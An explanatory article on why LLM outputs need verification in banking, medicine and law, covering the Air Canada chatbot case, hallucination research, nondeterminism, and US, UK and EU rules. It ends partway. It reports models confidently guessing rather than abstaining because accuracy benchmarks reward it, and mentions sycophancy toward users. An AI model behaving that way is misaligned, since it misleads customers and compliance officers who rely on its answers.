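# Requiring verifiable and dependable outputs from large language models in regulated industries

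## Why a language model's answer cannot be taken on trust in regulated work

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that produces output by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Banks, insurers, hospitals and law firms use LLMs to answer customers, summarise files, draft documents and prepare decisions. A wrong answer in this work can break a rule or harm someone, and it usually reads as well as a correct one.

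*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a misleading answer from an airline's chatbot. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt was booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by applying "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada ruled out any reduction once travel was complete. Moffatt relied on the reply, bought tickets there and back, and applied for the partial refund within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page, and the airline did not pay.

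Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found all of these. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another. The airline also invoked the terms of its tariff but never filed a copy. It had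 to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Business Law Today points out that the ruling has limited weight as precedent because it comes from a tribunal, not a court. Barry Sookman's legal commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats it as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. It is also uncertain whether the chatbot was an LLM, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists an invented fare policy for bereaved passengers among its examples of hallucination. LLMs are prone to this error, in which a model fluently states something that is false or that its sources do not support.

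### How a model produces text

Developers first pre-train an LLM by passing a very large amount of text through a network of numerical connections. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example with sample answers and with rewards for outputs that people prefer.

A trained model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the text so far is "You may claim the refund within". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, say 50% for "30", 30% for "90" and small probabilities for thousands of others. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The company's actual refund rules affect the output only if they were in the training text or someone has put them into the text the model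 is continuing. Even then, the output is a prediction of what would plausibly follow. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes models as working this way "rather than retrieving verified facts".

A language model's fluency is no sign that its answer is true. Models learn spelling and grammar very well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but many facts follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with photographs of pets. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no program, however advanced, can learn to label them with each animal's birthday.

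Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that comparison, turned the idea into a theorem. They linked two tasks, producing a valid statement and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but erroneous statements. Now test this sorter on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and call its share of mistakes err_sort. The share of errors in what the model itself generates, err, then obeys

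err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small, and the middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones must generate wrong ones, even if its training text contained no errors. The paper derives a rule of thumb for facts without any pattern: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

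In this respect, a footnote in one lender's fee schedule is much more like a birthday than like spelling. But the theorem concerns models fresh from pre-training, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The failure of post-training to bring LLMs closer to that behaviour still needs explaining.

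### Why training can reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' tendency to guess to the way the models are tested. Developers choose between versions of a model largely by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

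OpenAI published an example from its own models, tested on short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The first model ranks higher on accuracy, but anyone who has to act on the answers would prefer the second, which was wrong about a third as often.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If the model should answer only when it is more than a fraction t confident, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. With t at 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and abstaining is better. Without the penalty, the same answer has an expected score of 0.8. The right value of t depends on the harm an error would do,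 which a bank or hospital has to work out for itself because a general benchmark cannot account for it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested how a safeguard affects accuracy scores. Four leading models each answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained wherever the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for every model, but so did accuracy, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. This is good evidence that accuracy scores create a bad incentive, but it does not show how much of today's hallucination that incentive causes. Post-training can also introduce other faults, such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which matters when a compliance officer asks a model to confirm that a draft is acceptable.

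Models have improved considerably since these papers. On the factual recall test in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it cannot give the right one. Neither figure applies to an insurer's own claims files.

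### Why the same question can get different answers

Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Such variation is partly deliberate, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. An operator can switch this off by setting the temperature parameter to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

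A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is set to always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it adds the 0.1 last. A tiny difference may change which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

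Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the software add numbers in the same order at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a fix in open-source software for running models. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave fully consistent outputs on financial tasks at temperature zero under varying server load.

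Repeatability helps an auditor who wants to reproduce an output, but a repeatable output can still be wrong. For example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running each task several times and scoring it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. A task scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

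### What makes an industry regulated

Any company can lose a case like Moffatt's, which rested on ordinary consumer dealings. In a regulated industry, the law also imposes specific duties on how a firm treats customers, patients or clients. The firm has to keep records for inspection by a supervisor, such as a banking authority or a professional body, which can ask it to show that it met those duties. If it falls short, it faces penalties, sometimes including the loss of its licence to operate. Individual professionals can face penalties too. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined a claimant's lawyers $5,000 for filing court precedents that ChatGPT had made up.

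Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and without it the claim would have been much harder to prove. In practice, the burden of proof is different for a bank, which has to keep its own records and whose supervisor can act without a customer complaint. *LLM Output Drift* argues that the cost of checking outputs cancels the savings from automation in finance unless the outputs are repeatable. This seems to overstate what repeatability can do, since someone still has to check whether the repeated answer is right.

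### Four questions about one answer

People who ask whether they can trust an output may be asking any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Question | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this output correct? | Verification | A check that an output meets a stated standard, made without trusting the system that produced it |
| How often is this system correct? | Reliability | How often a system gives an acceptable output under stated conditions of use |
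| Why did the system give this output? | Explanation | An account of why a system gave an output; it is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output |
| Who answers for it? | Accountability | The condition in which people can examine, justify and contest a decision, and someone answers for it |

The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the chatbot's reply was wrong and that Air Canada was responsible for it. Moffatt did not need to know how often the chatbot misinformed customers or why it produced this reply to win, and both remained unknown.

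The questions can have different answers in other ways too, as a hypothetical loan application shows. A bank's written policy is to refuse a loan if the applicant's monthly debt payments, including those on the new loan, would exceed 40% of monthly income. An LLM reads an application and outputs: "Decline. Debt payments would exceed 40% of income."

Suppose a credit officer divides the applicant's verified debt payments of $1,720 by the verified income of $4,000. The result is 43%, so the refusal follows the policy. The officer has verified this answer but has learned almost nothing about whether the next applicant's will be correct, or why the model produced this one. The model also generated the sentence about debt payments, which can be true even if something else in the file, perhaps the applicant's postcode, tipped the output towards refusal.

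Suppose instead that nobody has checked this application, but the bank has tested the system on 1,000 past ones and found 970 answers correct. That is evidence of reliability, but it does not show whether this refusal is one of the correct answers or one of the errors. The figure also applies only to the model version, instructions and mix of applications used in the test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise ties a reported rate of incidents to a stated, versioned method of measurement and not to the model alone. Accuracy also does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

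Or suppose engineers establish that the model reached its output by taking the applicant's income from a payslip in the file and comparing the payments with the 40% limit. The bank now has a faithful explanation. But if the payslip is out of date and the applicant now earns $4,500, the payments come to about 38% of income. The refusal is then wrong under this rule, even though the explanation is accurate.

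A bank can set up accountability for a lending decision before anyone has checked the language model's output behind it. The bank can name an executive who answers for lending decisions, keep the application and the output on file, and let the applicant contest a refusal. The applicant then knows whom to challenge, but the executive still has to find out whether the refusal was right.

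## What regulators ask of AI outputs in finance, medicine and the EU

Regulators offer limited guidance to an executive who needs a standard for judging whether a refusal was right. The main texts in US banking, UK finance, US medicine and EU law set no maximum error rate for a language model. They call for varying combinations of evidence of accuracy, outputs that a professional can review, records, and people who can step in. Much of this is not yet binding.

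### The 2026 guidance for US banks

US bank supervisors wrote about the reliability of computer models long before LLMs. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on "model risk", usually cited by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other documents the OCC withdrew that day, including its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

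The agencies use "model" more narrowly than engineers do. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A program that estimates a borrower's probability of default from income and payment history is a clear example.

The agencies describe a thorough routine for such a model. Developers state its purpose and test whether it performs as intended, for instance on data they did not use to build it. Experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force a change then criticise it. Validation normally comes before first use and includes "outcomes analysis", a comparison of the model's outputs with what later happened. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank considers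 adjusting or rebuilding it. The bank also documents the model and keeps monitoring it, because customers and markets change. A vendor's model needs validation too, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

A bank could use much of this routine for an LLM, but outcomes analysis is harder to apply. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower defaults, but no later event shows whether an LLM summarised a complaint well. Someone has to judge the summary, and the bank has to decide what counts as a bad one.

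The agencies do not make the routine compulsory. They set no enforceable standards, and they promise that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, they can act if an untested model leads a bank to break lending law.

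Another footnote excludes LLMs from the guidance. The agencies leave out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by acting on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

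In June, the Daily Record (2026) reported a practical reason for regulators' silence. Its three sources said the technology was moving far faster than regulators could learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. They expected supervisors to rely on broad principles for the time being.

*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, supports the exclusion but criticises the OCC for putting nothing in its place. It argues that rigid application of the old guidance to LLMs was slowing thoughtful deployment, but that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI. The article adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act despite its label as guidance. This is a fair warning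 against taking "non-binding" too literally, although the parallel is imperfect because SR 11-7 contained no promise that non-compliance would go uncriticised.

### An LLM paired with a rule checker

Suppose the bank with the 40% debt limit adds a small fixed program to its system. The LLM reads the application, picks out the income and the debt payments, and proposes an answer. The program divides the payments by the income and blocks any answer that conflicts with the limit. The agencies do not discuss this combination, so its status under SR 26-2 has to be inferred from their definitions.

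SR 26-2 excludes the LLM because it is generative AI. It probably excludes the program too, because the agencies also exclude simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. (A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input.) Nothing in the guidance brings two excluded parts back into scope when a bank combines them, so the pair most likely falls outside SR 26-2.

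Oddly, the guidance on dependable models covers neither the bank's LLM nor the safeguard the bank added to make the LLM's answers more dependable.

Small changes in design could alter this conclusion. If the bank chose the 40% figure from a statistical study of defaults, a financial theory arguably underpins the rule, and the exclusion for rule-based software no longer clearly applies. The program may still fail the definition of a model, because it outputs a yes or a no rather than a quantitative estimate. A checker that uses past cases to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct is more likely to meet the definition, since it is statistical and produces a number. The LLM's errors can also matter if the income figure it extracts goes into the bank's default model. That model is in scope, and the agencies count the quality of inputs among the factors in its risk, so whoever validates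 it has good reason to check how often the LLM misreads payslips.

A system that the guidance does not cover is still subject to the law. For example, a bank must tell applicants why it refused them, whether or not an LLM helped with the decision.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. It gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence" in normal business, including credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

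The OCC's use of "superintelligence" is misleading because researchers generally reserve the term for AI that far surpasses people. The OCC takes its wording from an executive order and applies the term to everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of that technology. This definition includes ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of a system that meets this definition, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

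The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column below, which does not come from the OCC, applies each pillar to the hypothetical lender.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Whether the LLM may refuse a loan or only draft a recommendation |
| Risk | What follows if an output is not fit for purpose | A wrong refusal, and whether the bank can reverse it in time |
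| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | The rule checker, or an officer who approves each refusal |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | The executive who answers for lending decisions |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | A return to manual decisions after a faulty update |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Test results, records and internal audits |

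The OCC suggests classifying systems by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank gives them and how closely people supervise them, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. SR 26-2 most likely does not cover the LLM with a rule checker, but the OCC describes its own framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and its example shows that examiners may scrutinize a system even if it follows fixed rules. A checker that can release a refusal to a customer would deserve more scrutiny than one that flags drafts for an officer.

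According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach and when a person must review its work, both before deployment and again after a material change. The risk classification can reflect how reversible a decision is, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is and how well anyone can explain the output. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

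The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank that sends 10,000 automated replies a day can hardly have someone approve each one, but a person who only monitors may not notice a bad reply until the customer has read it.

Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, according to Morrison Foerster. This distinction is useful for setting a reliability requirement. The lender in the earlier example found 970 of 1,000 answers correct, but that average would be the same whether the 30 errors were all misspelt street names or all wrongful refusals. The OCC also accepts that some principles from its guidance on statistical models may help with LLMs, if banks adapt them to systems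 whose output varies and whose vendors keep updating them.

Almost every suggestion in the framework uses "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster read it as creating no supervisory expectations, standards or requirements, though it does show what examiners may consider. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite (a statement of how much risk they will accept) for these systems. It also repeats the OCC's general position that banks must operate safely, soundly and within the law, whatever technology they use. A bank with no test results for its LLM would therefore not breach the framework, but it would have little to show an examiner who doubted that the system was safe.

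### State bank examiners

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state agencies, announced a guide for state examiners (Targeted News Service, *CSBS Announces AI Supervisory Framework*, 2026). The guide helps examiners assess the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That share is by number, not size, and many of the largest banks are national banks supervised by the OCC. Still, many smaller lenders will first encounter AI supervision through the state examiners' playbook, which sets out questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk. It also covers generative AI, which federal model-risk guidance leaves out, according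 to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). The list of documents is probably the most practical part for a small bank, which can use it to see which records to create before an examiner asks for them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, published *AI in financial services* in October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. It collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement for firms to learn from. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its dealings with industry and its AI Lab, whose schemes let firms experiment with AI or try it in live conditions with the regulator's support.

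Examples of good practice show how a regulator is likely to interpret its rules, though they are not rules themselves. The most important rule for retail customers is the Consumer Duty, which has been binding since 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes, avoid causing foreseeable harm and give customers information they can understand and use. These duties apply whether a person or a program wrote the message.

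An insurer's chatbot could repeat Air Canada's mistake and promise a refund that the policy rules out. Under the Duty, firms are expected to test their communications where appropriate before sending them. An insurer can test a standard letter once and send it to everyone, but an LLM writes a new message each time, so the insurer can test only a sample in advance and must monitor the rest. In practice, complying with the Duty therefore depends on how reliable the LLM system is.

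British law also holds individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms assign areas of the business to named senior managers, and the regulator can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. These managers therefore have a personal reason to want test results on file.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, defined models more broadly than the US agencies later did. Its 2023 statement on model risk, SS1/23, includes methods with qualitative output, while the US agencies' SR 26-2 requires a quantitative estimate. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that are not models but materially affect decisions. For a bank with offices in London and New York, the PRA's approach to model risk could cover an LLM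 and a rule checker that the US approach leaves out.

### US medicine

In medicine, US law puts its weight on whether a professional can review an output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress took some software that supports clinical decisions out of that category. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
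2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions are set by statute and are therefore binding. The FDA interprets them in nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also see the relevant facts about the patient and be told if any are missing. Software for urgent decisions has trouble meeting this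 condition because a clinician in an emergency does not have time to review this information.

An LLM tool that recommends an antibiotic dose has a much better claim to meet the condition if it shows the patient's weight and kidney function beside the guideline passage that links them to the dose, because a pharmacist can then recalculate the dose in a minute. If the tool instead gives the dose with a fluent paragraph of reasons, the pharmacist may have nothing independent to check it against. The model generated the reasons in the same way as the dose, even though they may look like a basis for the recommendation.

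The condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, whether or not they do it. If a product meets all four conditions, it is not a device, and the FDA relies on the clinician's review instead of requiring proof of accuracy before sale. That is reasonable for a dose that a pharmacist can recalculate, but it is a weaker safeguard when the recommendation depends on 300 pages of records that the clinician used the software to avoid reading.

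The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a single, specific recommendation as a sign that the software was a device, because a list of options leaves more to the clinician's judgement. Since the January revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Adding poor options to the list would not have made anyone safer. But a single answer is easier to accept without thought, so it matters more that the tool clearly explains the basis for its recommendation.

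Software that fails a condition is generally a device, and its developer may have to show the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might handle such evidence for AI. The paper, which invites comments and creates no duties, places products on two axes of risk and lists ten elements of testing. It also suggests that developers could prove less before release in exchange for monitoring more afterwards.

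Monitoring a product in use can reveal dangerous errors that are too rare to show up reliably in testing. If a product makes such an error for one patient in 1,000, a test on 500 patients has about a 61% chance of finding none (0.999^500), while a year of use on 100,000 patients would produce about a hundred. But those hundred errors would affect patients, and monitoring finds only the errors that somebody recognises and reports. A fluent wrong answer is easy to miss. Relying on monitoring seems most defensible where an error is quick to notice and easy to reverse.

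### The EU's AI Act

Of these texts, only the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed, binding requirements specifically for AI systems. Most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into use under its own name. Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for noncompliance. Four of the Act's articles directly concern outputs.

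Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace situations that create a risk and monitor how the system operates. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not specify what a log for a credit or medical system must contain. For an LLM, a useful log would presumably include the input, the output and the model version, since an investigator could not reconstruct an answer without them.

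Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, the "deployer", to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider supplies instructions that state the system's purpose, its limitations, its tested accuracy and what could reduce that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions also describe how the system can help explain its output.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. As with the American condition on clinical software, the provider must make this oversight possible. Separately, the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

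Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider's instructions must include the level of accuracy and how it was measured. The Act sets no number, and the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose. "Consistently" seems to mean that a system declared 97% accurate should not fall to 90% after an update. It probably does not mean that the system must answer the same question in the same words every time.

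Who judges whether 97% is appropriate differs between banks and hospitals. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses it itself, while a medical device needs assessment by an independent body.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers only some uses of AI in finance and medicine. It includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not include systems for company loans or car insurance. In medicine, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The list separately includes the triage of emergency patients. For legal work, the list includes AI that helps courts research and apply the law, but not a law firm's own research tool. A customer-service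 chatbot like Air Canada's would normally fall outside Articles 12 to 15, although customers would have to know that they were dealing with AI.

Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. An LLM that summarises loan files for a bank may therefore not qualify, because a summary that assesses an applicant's finances could well count as profiling. A bank that uses a general-purpose LLM for credit scoring can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties above.

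An LLM with a rule checker is easier to classify under the EU AI Act than under the American guidance. A system that contains an LLM is an AI system, even if it also contains a checker. A fixed checker alone would probably not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. If the combined system evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, Articles 12 to 15 apply to all of it, including the checker.

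None of these requirements apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. If a provider follows an approved standard, its system is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, the provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. Industry groups had asked for more time on similar grounds. Civil-society organisations objected that people would go without protection while automated decisions spread, and the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties.

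The case for delay is strongest for Article 15, because a provider could spend heavily on tests and then find that the standard requires different ones. It is much weaker for logging and human oversight, which a bank can set up without waiting for standards. Delay was also not the only remedy, since the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when standards fail to appear. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. A delay limited to accuracy would have addressed the Commission's main complaint with less harm.

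### Whether any regulator requires formal proof

The US guidance, the conditions for clinical software and Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act do not require formal proof, although words such as "validation" and "assurance" might suggest that regulators want it. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps, each of which a computer can check, leading from stated rules and facts to a conclusion.

Financial, medical and EU regulators assume that some error will remain. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies write that material risk can persist even after rigorous validation, so they recommend monitoring. The AI Act calls for a declared level of accuracy, which would be pointless if every output had to come with a proof. The American rule on clinical software relies on a professional's judgement. The OCC asks for evidence that controls keep working, which tests or audits can supply.

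A firm may still find a formal check useful. If a program shows that a refusal follows from the written lending policy and the figures on file, an examiner can inspect the record and repeat the check. That would help with assurance under the OCC's framework, and perhaps with accuracy under Article 15. The bank would still have to meet the other demands, such as appointing a responsible executive, training the people who oversee the system and establishing that the payslip was current. A supplier that presents formal proof as a legal requirement is overstating the law.

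### The regimes compared

| Text | Does it cover LLMs? | Is it binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 (Federal Reserve, OCC) | No | No | For statistical models: accuracy, independent challenge and records |
| Bulletin 2026-54 (OCC) | Yes | No | Accuracy, records and oversight, in proportion to the possible harm |
| State examiners' playbook (Pape) | Yes | No, it is a resource for examiners | Records, in answer to examiners' questions |
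| Good practice examples (FCA) | Yes | No, but the Consumer Duty is | Under the Duty: good outcomes, clear information and monitoring |
| US conditions for clinical decision software | Yes | The statute is; the FDA's 2026 guidance is not | Reviewability by a health professional |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Yes | No | Accuracy, with more of the evidence coming after release |
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 15 | Yes, in high-risk uses | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Records, reviewability, oversight and accuracy |

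## Setting an error limit and testing against it

Because no regulator names a maximum error rate, each firm has to choose its own. The hypothetical lender might decide that no more than 0.4% of its automatic refusals may be wrong, and would then need enough evidence to show that the system stays within that limit. The measured error rate depends heavily on what the lender counts as an error, so the same system can look excellent under one definition and poor under another.

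### What counts as one error

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluates eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a body of law for relevant passages and have a language model answer from them. One system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 149 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On average, 1.5% of the claims in an answer lacked support, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The second figure is much higher because answers made about 18 claims each. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.985^18).

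A supplier could truthfully advertise a 1.5% error rate to a law firm whose lawyers would then find something unsupported in one of every five answers. It is more sensible to measure errors per unit that someone will act on. That unit is the whole reply for a chatbot, and the decision together with the stated reason for the lender, which must tell applicants why it refused them. For a file summary, the definition of an error also needs to cover omissions, since a summary can leave out a missed mortgage payment without containing a false sentence.

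For legal research, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether the authority cited for each important claim supports it and applies in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A test that checked only whether each authority exists would miss those errors.

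The definition of an error also has to be precise enough for two reviewers, working separately, to reach the same verdict. "The refusal was unreasonable" is too vague. "The written policy, applied to the documents on file, required an approval" is much better, but it would not count a refusal based on an out-of-date payslip as an error. A bank that wants to count such refusals has to define errors by the applicant's true income and pay someone to establish it for every test case.

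### Ranking errors by harm

Errors also differ in cost. Suppose one lending system makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and each costs €20 to fix, for a total of €600. Another makes only five, but one leads to a €50,000 settlement. The second system is more accurate, at 99.5% against 97%, but its errors cost over 80 times as much. The bank therefore needs a separate error limit for each class of harm, much as the OCC's framework sorts uses into risk tiers.

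Rare severe errors appeared in the legal tests too. Most of the faulty answers that Das and colleagues examined had a single unsupported claim. But another GPT-5 system, which used a different search method, made eight unsupported claims in one GDPR answer and nine in one civil-law answer. Its average of about 5% unsupported claims doesn't show these severe cases.

Das and colleagues also counted claims that contradict the law separately from claims that merely lack support. This ranking is useful in principle, but their figures are questionable. For several systems, they report more answers with a contradiction than answers with any unsupported claim, which is impossible under the paper's own definitions.

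Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, uses a blunter rule for severe errors in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every grading criterion. A hospital could apply the same rule to dosage errors in discharge letters.

### When to answer and when to defer

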